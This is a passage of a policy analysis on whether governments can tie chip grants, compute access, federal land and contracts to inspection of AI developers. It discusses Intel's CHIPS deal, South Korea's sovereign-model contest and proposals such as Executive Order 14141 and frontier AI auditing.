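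The ban on expansion is the only substantial long-term duty that survived intact, because its ten-year term runs from the date of the award and does not depend on completion. If Intel had broken the ban in July 2025, Commerce could have reclaimed about $2.2 billion. Since the August payment, it could reclaim the full $7.865 billion. But it might not, because the government now owns a large block of Intel's shares, and demanding that much cash would lower their value.

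The five obligations that the two sides kept all seem to follow duties that Congress wrote into the CHIPS Act. The promises to workers, for instance, match a statutory condition that applicants must have made commitments on training and on jobs for disadvantaged people (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Semiconductor incentives*). Commerce had added the inspection visits, the profit-sharing and the milestones by contract, so it could give them up.

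### What Intel announced and what it filed

The deal ended the profit-sharing but not all of the clawbacks. Intel had written in its press release of 22 August that the "claw-back and profit-sharing provisions" attached to the $2.2 billion it had already received "will be eliminated", to give it "permanency of capital". But in the filing a week later, it listed the restrictions on foreign expansion, joint research and use of the funds as still in force, and told investors that a breach could lead to "potential repayment of some or all of the awards".

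The filing should carry more weight than the press release, because it had the signed contract attached, while the press release described a plan. The difference probably came from five days of legal drafting. Commerce had promised to release Intel only as far as the law allowed, which did not include dropping the guardrails.

Intel's press release accurately described the government's stake as passive, with no seat on the board and no "other governance or information rights". With the change, Commerce gave up the power it had as a funder to send in auditors and demand project records. It also did not negotiate a board seat or a right to internal reports, which large investors sometimes get, so it is left with Intel's published accounts.

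In the first filing, Intel warned shareholders that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that all or part of the deal was unauthorised or void. Commerce may also change the share agreement without Intel's consent if it needs to do so to comply with a new federal law. Congress could therefore pass a law restoring the government's right to inspect Intel's factories, which the government had already bought by contract.

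### What Commerce can still see

Without the contract, Commerce has only the powers it holds over every CHIPS recipient, and nearly all of them concern documents. Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, the Secretary may ask an applicant for records and information "to review the status of a covered entity", and the applicant must provide them. But the words "applicant" and "status" make this sound like a check on whether a firm qualifies for support. Intel could argue that the power does not reach a company that applied in 2023 and has received all its money.

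Commerce also keeps its powers to review a suspected guardrail breach, and under Intel's contract, if Intel fails to preserve records once a review has begun, Commerce may take that as a sign that it broke the ban. Congress seems to have expected from early on that companies would bring evidence to the government, rather than the government going to look for it. A draft amendment published by Senator Cotton's office would have had the Secretary ask a company for "tangible proof" that it had stopped a prohibited expansion, and given it 45 days to respond.

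Other watchdogs keep some powers. The inspector general can subpoena documents under the general law on inspectors general, and the CHIPS Act still requires GAO to audit the programme. If Intel's certificate of its spending was false, the Justice Department could sue under the False Claims Act. These powers work best when someone already has a suspicion. None of them gives the government what section 7.3.1 had provided, an ordinary right to visit a factory and check that it matches the paperwork.

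### Other companies' agreements

Intel's filings don't show what other recipients, such as Micron and GlobalFoundries, agreed to or managed to keep. But it would be surprising if inspection had been unique to Intel. Much of section 7.3.1, including the required help with GAO's audits and guardrail reviews, serves the programme as a whole, so Commerce had the same reasons to want access to other recipients.

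There is less reason to assume that other recipients' agreements lost their inspection terms in the same way. Commerce has amended many of these agreements since January 2025, but an amendment that postpones an opening date need not change the inspection terms. The companies to watch are those that gave the government shares, because Intel's release was part of what the government gave in exchange for stock.

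Commerce has continued to make awards. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million in research incentives, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries (Jamison, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, 2026). On 24 November it finalized an award of up to $38 million to the quantum-computing company Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

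The government paid Intel billions and became a major shareholder, yet it has no special right to information. What officials may see at any of these companies would therefore depend on the contract, even if the government held a stake. The contract terms matter more at a private company, which need not publish accounts as a listed company like Intel does, so a shareholder without information rights may learn very little. A letter of intent normally comes before the binding contract, so where Commerce has signed only the letter, it can still ask for those rights.

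## What do public compute programmes ask of AI developers today?

Computing time, unlike Intel's grant, runs out, and users have to ask for more. Several governments already provide it on a large scale. Most of their programmes serve academics and small firms, and require little more than a description of the project and a report on the results. South Korea, by contrast, rents chips for a few companies competing to build a national AI model, examines how they trained their models, and drops the companies that fail.

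| Programme | What the state provides | Main users | What decides whether support continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Time on university machines with about 1,360 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, older chips, and cloud and model credits from companies | Researchers, teachers, some small firms | A new application after 12 months |
| Genesis Mission (US) | Supercomputers, data and joint projects at the national laboratories | Laboratories and partner companies, including frontier developers | The agreement with each partner |
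| AI Research Resource (UK) | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine called Dawn | Researchers and smaller firms | A new application when the time runs out |
| AI Factories (EU) | Shared supercomputers at 19 AI Factories; planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips each | Start-ups, small firms, researchers | A new application when the time runs out |
| Sovereign model project (South Korea) | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for each team | Three competing teams | An evaluation about every six months |
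| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips in 2025, at a subsidised price | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | Approval of each project |
| GENIAC (Japan) | Subsidised time on commercial clouds | Japanese model developers | Selection for the next cycle |

### The programmes built for researchers

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) shows how light the usual terms are. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024 and says it has since supported over 800 research projects through it. In September 2026 NSF set up a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run, as Bruch (2026) reported for the centre.

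An application to the NAIRR Pilot takes less than three pages. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, tell applicants to state their scientific goal, calculate how much computing they need, and name every member of the team, including students. At least two reviewers read each proposal. Successful applicants have 12 months to use their computing time, must publish their results openly and report on progress, and appear on a public list. Early on, the Pilot asked for updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, followed by a final report. Dahan and colleagues mention no penalty for users who fail to report. The obvious penalty would be to reject their next application, which would matter to a doctoral student partway through an experiment.

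Companies have only a small role in NAIRR. The *NAIRR Program* call for proposals from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a national supercomputing centre, is open to start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Anthropic and OpenAI take part as suppliers, giving researchers access to their models, so the government cannot pressure either company by withholding NAIRR time.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, involves frontier developers directly. By the end of that year the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to apply AI to science at the national laboratories. But the companies mostly bring models and equipment to the laboratories. The order required the department to vet outside users and set security rules for them. These measures protect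 the government's data from its partners but do not let officials see how a partner develops its models elsewhere.

Britain and the EU allocate time on public supercomputers to individual projects, much as NAIRR does. The EU's gigafactories could change this if they are built, because 100,000 chips would be enough to interest a large developer, and the EU could set the access terms before any developer started using them. India works more like a bulk buyer. Its IndiaAI Mission, for which the cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) in March 2024, pays part of the price when approved users rent chips from private data-centre companies. The start-up Sarvam AI won the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months in 2025 to build an Indian language model.

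Japan's GENIAC is also meant for companies. According to METI, Japan's economy ministry, one team in the programme's first cycle made its methods openly accessible while another planned to sell access to its speech models, so a team could evidently keep its commercial advantage and still get the subsidy.

### How the Korean contest works

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to develop a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, and backed them with 200 billion won, or about $150 million (The Asia Business Daily, *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*).

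The teams receive training data as well as chips. For the second half of 2026, the ministry promised about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from around 768 in the first half. It put the rental cost at about 40 billion won ($30 million) a team for six months, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, a report on the ministry's briefing. At that price, each team must be getting about 1,000 chips, since sharing them among the three teams would make the rent per chip implausibly high.

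That support matters much more to some teams than to others. Motif Technologies, a start-up that joined later, raised 24 billion won in its latest funding round, less than six months of the chips would have cost it. Upstage has won approval for a 560 billion won equity investment from the state-backed National Growth Fund, 14 times the value of six months of chips. Both figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* ("Dokpamo" is the project's Korean nickname). So the ministry could pressure a company like Motif by threatening to take away its chips, but a threat from the fund would be more serious for Upstage.

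The teams keep their chips only if they pass a review about every six months. In the first review, which ended on 15 January 2026, teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert assessment and 25 for the opinions of 49 professional users, including heads of AI start-ups. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7.

The expert assessment is the closest that any of these programmes comes to an inspection. Ten outside specialists read each team's technical report and the log files from its training runs, to judge how the team had developed the model and how independently, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet. Each team had to be able to show three things:

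- that it had designed the model and trained it from scratch. It could use open-source designs, but had to reset the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and train them itself.
- that it could keep developing and running the model without outside control, so that no foreign company could cut off the service or gain access to state secrets.
- that it had credited the work it built on and obeyed the licences.

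A training log can settle part of the first question. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and the log records its error, called the loss, during training. A model that starts from random weights does no better than guessing at first. If it chooses among 100,000 possible pieces of text, its loss starts at about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000, and then falls steeply. The loss would start far lower if the team had begun with someone else's finished model. A dishonest team could fake the log, so an examiner would want to compare it with the machine owner's records.

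### Why Naver lost its place

Naver Cloud, part of one of South Korea's largest internet companies, had a benchmark score good enough to advance. But the ministry eliminated it because its model contained video and audio encoders from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate network that turns pictures or sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver had used Alibaba's weights without further training.

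Naver had disclosed this in its technical report, so officials did not need to investigate (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026)). Outsiders had also raised concerns before the decision. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports an analysis that found 99.51% similarity between Naver's vision encoder and Alibaba's. The measure, cosine similarity, compares the direction of two long lists of numbers, and networks trained separately from random starting points would normally score close to zero. Outsiders can run this check only if the developer has released the model's weights, which is not the case for most of the models that frontier developers sell.

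Naver answered that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry said the explanation came too late to count (The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026)).

The ministry applied its project notice correctly to Naver, though the notice was a fairly crude way to measure dependence on China. It defined an independent model as one whose developer does everything from design to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. Naver had not done that for the encoders, and it had not asked in advance whether they were allowed. Naver still has a reasonable defence. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, noted that the encoders are separate neural networks. The ministry called outside encoders common practice and saw no licensing problem. Alibaba also can't take back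 weights that Naver has already downloaded, so the encoders gave Alibaba little control over the Korean model.

It also enforced the written terms when doing so was awkward. The plan had been to eliminate one team, and NC AI had already come last, so dropping Naver left the contest with one team fewer than planned. Commerce, by contrast, gave up most of its conditions on Intel without any breach. The expert panel was more lenient with Upstage and SK Telecom, which were criticised for how they had credited others' work. It considered this an ethical lapse and let both through.

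The penalty was mild. Naver lost the chips for later rounds, but the ministry invited it to reapply for the vacant place and promised not to count the first result against it. Naver said that day that it respected the decision and was not considering a second attempt, Digital Today reported. Companies that can carry on without the state's chips lose little by leaving such a programme.

### What has happened since January

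Motif took the vacant place, and the four teams started on their second models before the ministry had published detailed rules on originality. According to Digital Today, some participants did not know whether the technology they were combining would count against them. The ministry consulted the industry before the August review, and the experts again checked for a minimum standard of originality in addition to scoring.

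On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had the best result of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used outside benchmark. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported that Motif scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about four, and the ministry said that Motif had done less well on practical use. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry initially withheld the rankings, but on 27 August it published the totals: 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif (이 (2026), in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a column about the dispute). In October the other three teams remained in the contest without Motif.

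The August review also produced an accusation that was harder to check than Naver's encoders. An American data company, AfterQuery, had reportedly approached the teams in July with data and methods for raising particular benchmark scores. Training a model to do well on a known test, called "benchmaxxing", makes the score a poor guide to the model's ability. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, to investigate. It found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry left the matter out of its scoring.

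People in the industry were not convinced. They pointed out that Artificial Analysis has only black-box access, meaning it receives a model's answers, which cannot show what data a team used or how it trained (서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*). The ministry was in a good position to ask for evidence about training, since its experts had read the teams' training logs in January and three of the companies wanted another six months of chips. It could have required each of them to hand over its purchase records and a list of its training data. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that expert review supported the finding, but the ministry did not explain what the experts had looked at.

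By autumn the ministry was less sure of the contest. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how fast the leading models were improving, officials conceded that the 95% target had become harder to reach. They considered whether to hold the final evaluation and decided to go ahead. The ministry now expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, a little later than planned. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry will also start a separate programme for frontier models in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), more than 23 times the contest's original budget. Lee also quotes academics who doubt that the country needs both, because companies and public bodies will probably choose whichever model is better.

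For the three remaining teams, this makes the reward for passing uncertain, which weakens their reason to put up with an intrusive review.

### What the owner of the computers can see

A state that runs the machines doesn't have to ask developers for compute logs, because its own scheduling software records the chips, hours and account used for each job. The computing centre can also measure electricity use and how much data enters or leaves the building. On the academic machines that the US National Science Foundation funds, staff at each site review users' progress and approve requests, according to ACCESS, the programme that allocates them.

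These records are enough to estimate the size of a training run. Suppose a team uses 1,000 B200 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform at most about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the run achieves a plausible 40% of that, the total is 1,000 × 2.2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds, or about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate could be wrong by half and still be useful for enforcing a rule about runs above a certain size. Account names are less reliable, because a user can share a login or work for someone else.

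The purpose of a job is much harder to determine. When thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data, their owner can reasonably guess that someone is training a large model. But power use would look much the same whether the model was learning to write poetry or to break into computer networks. Safety tests are shorter and involve sending many questions to a finished model, which resembles ordinary use. So the records could not show whether a company had tested its model for biological weapons risks, let alone whether it had done so properly.

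Administrators can often read a user's unencrypted files, which would answer many of these questions, but the terms of use determine whether they are allowed to. A developer with valuable trade secrets would try to rule out such access, and newer chips can keep a job's memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A government that wants access would have to say so before the company starts using the machine.

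Renting compute also makes verification harder. South Korea rents the chips for its contest, India's users rent from private firms, and at least one GENIAC team worked on Google's cloud. In these cases the cloud company normally holds the logs, and the government can see them only if a contract gives it that right. That right is easy to include in the rental contract, because the cloud company is a paid supplier with no model of its own to protect, unless it also competes in the contest.

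A contract for one set of machines does not cover what a developer does on another. The GENIAC team with a 172-billion-parameter model told METI that it would continue pre-training after its time on Google's cloud ended. The team was open about this and did nothing wrong, but the records from the subsidised period would show only part of the computing that went into the final model.

Naver's encoders are another example of this gap. Copying finished weights takes almost no computing, so no large job would have appeared in anyone's log. An examiner with complete records might have noticed that no run had trained the encoders, but Naver could have replied that it had trained them on its own machines. To refute that, the examiner would have needed Naver's records too, or the weights.

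### Safety inspection of the developer

Neither NAIRR nor the Korean project requires developers to consent to safety inspections, and the other five programmes are not publicly known to do so. The seven programmes' conditions concern the project, its results or the security of the machines. None is known to give officials the right to visit a developer's own data centre, question its staff or test a model it trained with private money.

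South Korea tests the safety of the models that teams submit. In January, the National Information Society Agency, a public body, ran a benchmark worth 10 points that included reliability and safety tests conducted with the country's AI Safety Institute. In August, the benchmark was worth 15 points and covered seven fields, including safety and reliability (서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*). If the seven counted equally, those two were worth about four points out of 100. A team with an unsafe model could have made up the loss by scoring slightly higher with users. By contrast, Naver was eliminated over originality despite good scores elsewhere.

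The ministry could make safety a similar minimum standard without redesigning the contest. Its panel already reads technical reports and training logs, so it could also ask for dated safety tests and interview the engineers who ran them. The ministry could add the standard before any new round, since it describes its criteria as a "moving target" that changes every six months as AI advances (Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*). A CHIPS agreement, by contrast, fixes most of its terms before the first payment.

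However, the ministry also agrees the criteria with the teams, which are unlikely to volunteer for a harder test. Three teams remain for two places, so the ministry can lose only one before a place goes unfilled. A panel would in any case see only what a team submits to the contest. LG and SK Telecom are large companies that might train other models, and the contest doesn't oblige them to show those to officials.

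The frontier programme gives the government a better opportunity, because it involves far more money and no competitor has a place in it yet. The government is still considering what incentives to offer the contest's finalists if they join. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, has urged it to say first what the new programme is meant to achieve and how long it will take. The government could also decide then, before the programme begins in March, whether developers must open their records and sites to safety inspectors.

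## Which proposals would tie public support to inspection consent?

Since at least 2023, researchers have urged governments to make AI developers accept scrutiny in return for something they need, and the United States briefly adopted a version of the idea. In January 2025 President Biden ordered companies building AI data centres on federal land to let the government test the models they kept there. President Trump revoked the order six months later, before the Energy Department invited bids for its sites.

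Few proposals make consent to inspection a condition of public support. Most would require a company to protect its computers against thieves or submit its models for testing, and few include a right to enter a building or question staff. Several do not specify what a company would lose by refusing.

| Proposal | Benefit offered | Access demanded | Who inspects | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
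| Executive Order 14141 (2025) | Federal land for data centres, with priority for permits | Model testing, security standards, names of investors | US AI Safety Institute, for the models | None stated for refusing model tests |
| Special compute zones (2025) | Faster permits, help with finance | Security standards, break-in tests, staff screening | Defence and intelligence agencies | Not stated, beyond losing the benefit |
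| Chips for supervised developers (2024) | Freedom to buy advanced chips in bulk | Risk assessments, usage reports, data-centre audits, model tests | Regulators and independent auditors | No chips, and possible sanctions |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | Chips, cloud computing and a share of AI's gains, for member states | Checks on how each state regulates its developers | An international body and other members | Expulsion and loss of chips |
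| "More compute, more responsibility" (2023) | More compute | Additional review | Not stated | Not stated |
| Audits for government suppliers (2026) | Government contracts | An audit of a set depth | Accredited private auditors | No contract |

### Land in exchange for model testing

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before he left office. The official text, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on their land where companies could build data centres capable of training frontier models. The companies would own the buildings and lease the land at market rent. They would also pay for construction and the government's environmental reviews, so the benefit to them was a large site and priority for permits. Agencies aimed to issue every construction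 permit by the end of 2025, and Biden wanted the data centres at full capacity by the end of 2027.

In return, the order set out ten kinds of lease term. Four would have opened the lessee to outside scrutiny:

- The owner or operator had to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute to allow research and evaluations on any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site".
- It had to work with the government on regular assessments of what models developed there meant for national security.
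- It had to follow security standards, chosen by the Commerce Department, that protected the buildings, the equipment and the model weights.
- It had to report who had invested in the project, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds.

An applicant also had to submit a plan for the frontier training it intended to do at the site. Officials could later have compared that plan with what the company did.

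The testing duty was usefully broad because it would have covered even a model trained on private land if the company then ran it from the federal site. A company could have avoided the duty only by keeping the model off federal land.

But the order gave nobody an express right to walk through the data centre, read its compute logs or interview its engineers. It also put the testing duty on whoever owned or operated the data centre, while allowing other companies to work in the building. A cloud company could therefore have signed the memorandum without any say over its tenant's models. The departments could have closed this gap by making each lessee pass the duty on to its tenants, but the order did not tell them to.

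Biden's order also set no penalty for refusing a test. It mentions "appropriate penalties" only for breaking rules, which the Defense Department had a year to write, on protecting computing hardware. For everything else, the government would have relied on its ordinary remedies as a landlord. A memorandum of understanding is usually not a binding contract, so a company might have signed one to satisfy its lease and then cooperated slowly. The departments also had to include the lease terms only as far as they judged it appropriate and consistent with national defence or the public interest.

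On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked the order and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order still offers federal land, and it directs the Commerce Secretary to launch an initiative that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. A data centre qualifies if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The order does not require recipients to open their models to testing.

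One clause in the order may discourage agencies from adding conditions. Federal aid is exempt from environmental review if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it, and the order presumes the agency lacks that control when the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. An agency that sought some control over what a data centre did might weaken that presumption and bring back the delay the order was meant to remove. A right to inspect records probably wouldn't amount to substantial control, but a cautious lawyer might leave it out anyway.

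The next day, the Department of Energy named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). The law firm Perkins Coie lists proposal deadlines from 7 November 2025 to 30 January 2026. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* describes one or more long-term leases at Oak Ridge that companies would fund entirely themselves. It advertises the offer as "more than a ground lease" because the companies would be next to a national laboratory.

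Any duty to accept testing at these sites would now have to come from the department's own lease terms, since no presidential order requires it. The department is still in a good position to ask for one, because it will be the landlord for decades.

The administration did not object to model testing itself. It had given up a way to require testing at some companies, and by May 2026 it was seeking testing through voluntary agreements.

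### Faster permits for stronger security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published its plan for "special compute zones" soon after Biden's order. In these zones, the federal government would help companies build computing clusters of at least five gigawatts, which need as much power as several nuclear plants produce. It would speed up permits, lend money for new power stations, and order manufacturers to deliver turbines and transformers to the zones first.

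IFP chose speed as the reward because electricity is a small cost for an AI company. By its figures, a data centre built around Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, while a year's power cost about $550 per chip. If 100,000 chips stood idle for a year because the power station was late, the company would waste over $1.1 billion. Free electricity for the same year would save it only about $55 million.

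In return, the companies would have to meet a list of existing security standards, including the Pentagon's highest certification level for defence contractors. Government hackers would regularly try to break into the data centres, and agencies such as the FBI would help screen staff with access to sensitive hardware or data.

These checks are more intrusive than anything in Biden's order, but they would test the developer's security. A team that broke into a data centre would learn whether a foreign spy could steal the model, not whether the developer had tested it for biological weapons risks or told the truth about the results.

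IFP argues that companies spend too little on security because they are racing each other, and a company that spends more falls behind. If all of them need the permits, all of them can accept the security condition without falling behind. The same should be true of the staff time and release delays that come with inspection. The argument fails if one large developer finds enough power on private land and never applies for a permit.

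It is less clear what would happen to a company that got its permits and then let its security lapse. IFP cites the CHIPS Act's clawbacks as a precedent. These would suit a loan, but the government would struggle to revoke a permit once the power station was running and other customers depended on it.

Trump's July order gave companies much of what IFP had wanted, including federal land, quicker reviews and possible loans. It left out the security commitments IFP had meant companies to make in return.

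### Chips as the reward

Advanced chips may be the one thing that a frontier developer can't do without. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments let a company gather the vast numbers of chips needed for frontier training only if it accepts oversight. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

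Oversight would deepen in stages. A developer would first have to submit a risk assessment before each large training run and explain how it protects its model weights. Auditors would then receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. To check the reports, they could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would not need to see what the chip was computing. Inspectors might later visit to check the hardware for tampering. Independent testers would examine the finished models, perhaps with access to the weights.

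A company that refused would not get the chips. The government would also stop training runs that broke the rules, and could punish the developer and the data centre responsible.

Belfield thinks this leverage would last because chips are hard to stockpile. They become outdated within years or even months, so a developer has to keep buying them. This gives chip access an advantage over a grant. But a developer that had just filled a new data centre could refuse inspectors and still train competitive models for a year or two. To address this, Belfield proposes that manufacturers build enforcement into the chip, so that it slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed approval. He places this in a later phase because engineers still have to work out how to do it without making the chips slower or less secure.

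This is the strongest penalty in any of the proposals, but it is hardly a subsidy, because the developer would pay full price and the government would only give permission to buy. Applying it to companies that train domestically would probably require a new law, because export controls only cover sales abroad.

Belfield would apply the same rule to countries. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. That agency might also inspect data centres, but he treats this as a distant goal and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to settle its model inspection agreement.

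O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, made a similar argument two months earlier. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the gains from AI with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from outsiders. Experts from an international organisation would check each state's compliance, or the members would check each other. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and so losing access to frontier hardware and software.

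Under O'Keefe's scheme, inspectors would check whether a government regulated its developers properly, so companies would not be asked to consent to anything. O'Keefe admits that a government may be tempted to go easy on a company it sees as a national champion, and adds that it would be harder still to make states regulate models they build themselves.

He also sees a danger in subsidies generally, because a country that receives computing hardware or model weights from the members could leave the agreement and keep them. He therefore wants benefits that are generous but hard to keep after leaving, though he does not claim to know how to design them. Some of the options he lists, such as subsidised access to a model, would clearly be harder to keep than others, such as cash.

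The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford, proposed a much vaguer version in response to a White House request for advice. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) recommended additional review for companies that want more compute, under the slogan "more compute, more responsibility". They reasoned that computing power roughly indicates how capable a model will be, so the burden would grow with the risk. They did not specify who would carry out the review, what the reviewers could see or what would happen if a company refused. Elsewhere in the submission, they suggested a voluntary pilot in which developers could give a government body direct access to a model shortly before its release.

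### Audits as a condition of government business

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments buy AI services for sensitive areas such as health and defence only from developers that have passed an independent audit. This is the most direct link between a public benefit and verification access. The audit itself is the condition, whereas the other proposals mostly attach some checking to a security requirement. Buying a service differs from subsidising a company, but the developer would likewise accept verification in return for public money.

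The government would specify the depth of the audit on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues think the leading developers should reach soon, auditors need more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody has the methods to do that yet.

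The access could include a model's internals, its training process, the company's use of its computing power, records of its decisions, and interviews with staff. This covers nearly everything an inspector would want, and far more than Biden's order did. Private firms would do the audits, under a supervisor modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. The supervisor could withdraw a firm's accreditation, which should make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

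A developer that refused inspection would lose its government contract. Brundage and colleagues concede that this wouldn't reach every company, because some frontier developers don't sell to the government. They also discuss others' proposal to protect developers from certain lawsuits if they submit to audits. They warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing" and leave almost everyone else worse off. The same warning applies to subsidies, because a government that pays for access and gets a superficial check may be worse off than one that paid nothing if the public takes the check as proof of a real inspection.

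Brundage and colleagues want governments to help fund research into better audit methods and leading developers to take part in trials. A funder could easily make openness to audit a condition of such a research grant, but they do not propose this. Proposals for loans and loan guarantees have much the same gap. IFP would attach security terms to federal lending, and Trump's initiative offers loans and loan guarantees without requiring recipients to accept testing. The main frontier AI bills before Congress in late 2026 would make evaluations compulsory and offer developers nothing in exchange.

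*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, Haydn Belfield and dozens of other researchers, recommended that governments pay for more academic computing power so that university researchers could check companies' claims. Unlike proposals that tie support to inspection, this one has the advantage that developers could not refuse, because it does not require their consent. But the academics could test only what a company had published or put on sale, so they could not find out when it had run its own safety tests.

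### Delay, clutter and rivals abroad

People who want data centres built quickly object that every condition causes delay. IFP raised this objection to Biden's order, even though it supports conditions in principle. Building on federal land triggers an environmental review, and the order had no full plan for shortening it. The order also required companies to secure enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, although IFP thought gas turbines would have to supply much of the power in the near term.

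The complaint is fair, but it hardly applies to model testing. A company had to arrange its clean power by the time the data centre opened, so a shortage could have delayed the whole project. Testing could not have started until there was a model, and by then the data centre would have been finished. Testing might have delayed a release, which matters a great deal to a developer, but not the construction.

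Belfield responds to concerns about delay by arguing that very few companies train frontier models, that each does so only once or twice a year, and that they already assess the risks when they plan a run. He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs. That is plausible for paperwork but less so for pre-release testing, especially now that companies release new models so often.

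Biden's order also shows the risk of bundling a condition with too many others. Besides the ten kinds of lease term, it listed sixteen criteria for choosing the winners, including labour standards, water use and the effect on local electricity bills. The White House justified the revocation in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), saying that the old order would have saddled developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The revocation removed the model-testing requirement along with the rest. An order that required only testing and security might have survived, since the same administration later sought testing agreements of its own.

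The hardest objection to answer is that companies can build elsewhere. Gulf states offer cheap energy and sovereign wealth funds that can pay for construction, and IFP reported that the United Arab Emirates expected its data centres to use three times as much power in 2026 as in 2022. IFP replies that the United States has better engineers and better protection against theft, and that companies building abroad risk running into American chip export controls. The export-control argument has since weakened. IFP's example was a Biden rule that capped the number of chips many foreign data centres could receive, and the Trump administration was already replacing that rule by May 2025.

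Belfield answers more firmly that the countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them are all American allies, and would have no reason to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their own rules. He accepts that importers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent being told what to do. He also accepts that restrictions encourage smuggling, but replied that smuggling already existed and was fairly small. Eight months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described chip smuggling to China as large-scale.

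Carnegie also argued against overusing chips as leverage, because if Washington controls them too tightly, American companies will lose major foreign markets and AI development will probably slow. It still favoured different rules for different groups of countries, and wanted to use chips to strike deals with states geopolitically between the United States and China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) similarly recommended that the United States keep building data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided the projects included security measures.

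Deals like these could also include inspection terms. An American developer that moved its training to the Gulf to avoid inspectors at home would still need American chips there, so the US government could make the same access a condition of the export licence. It would be strange, however, to demand that access abroad while offering federal land and loans at home without it.

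## Can a government lawfully make inspection the price of support?

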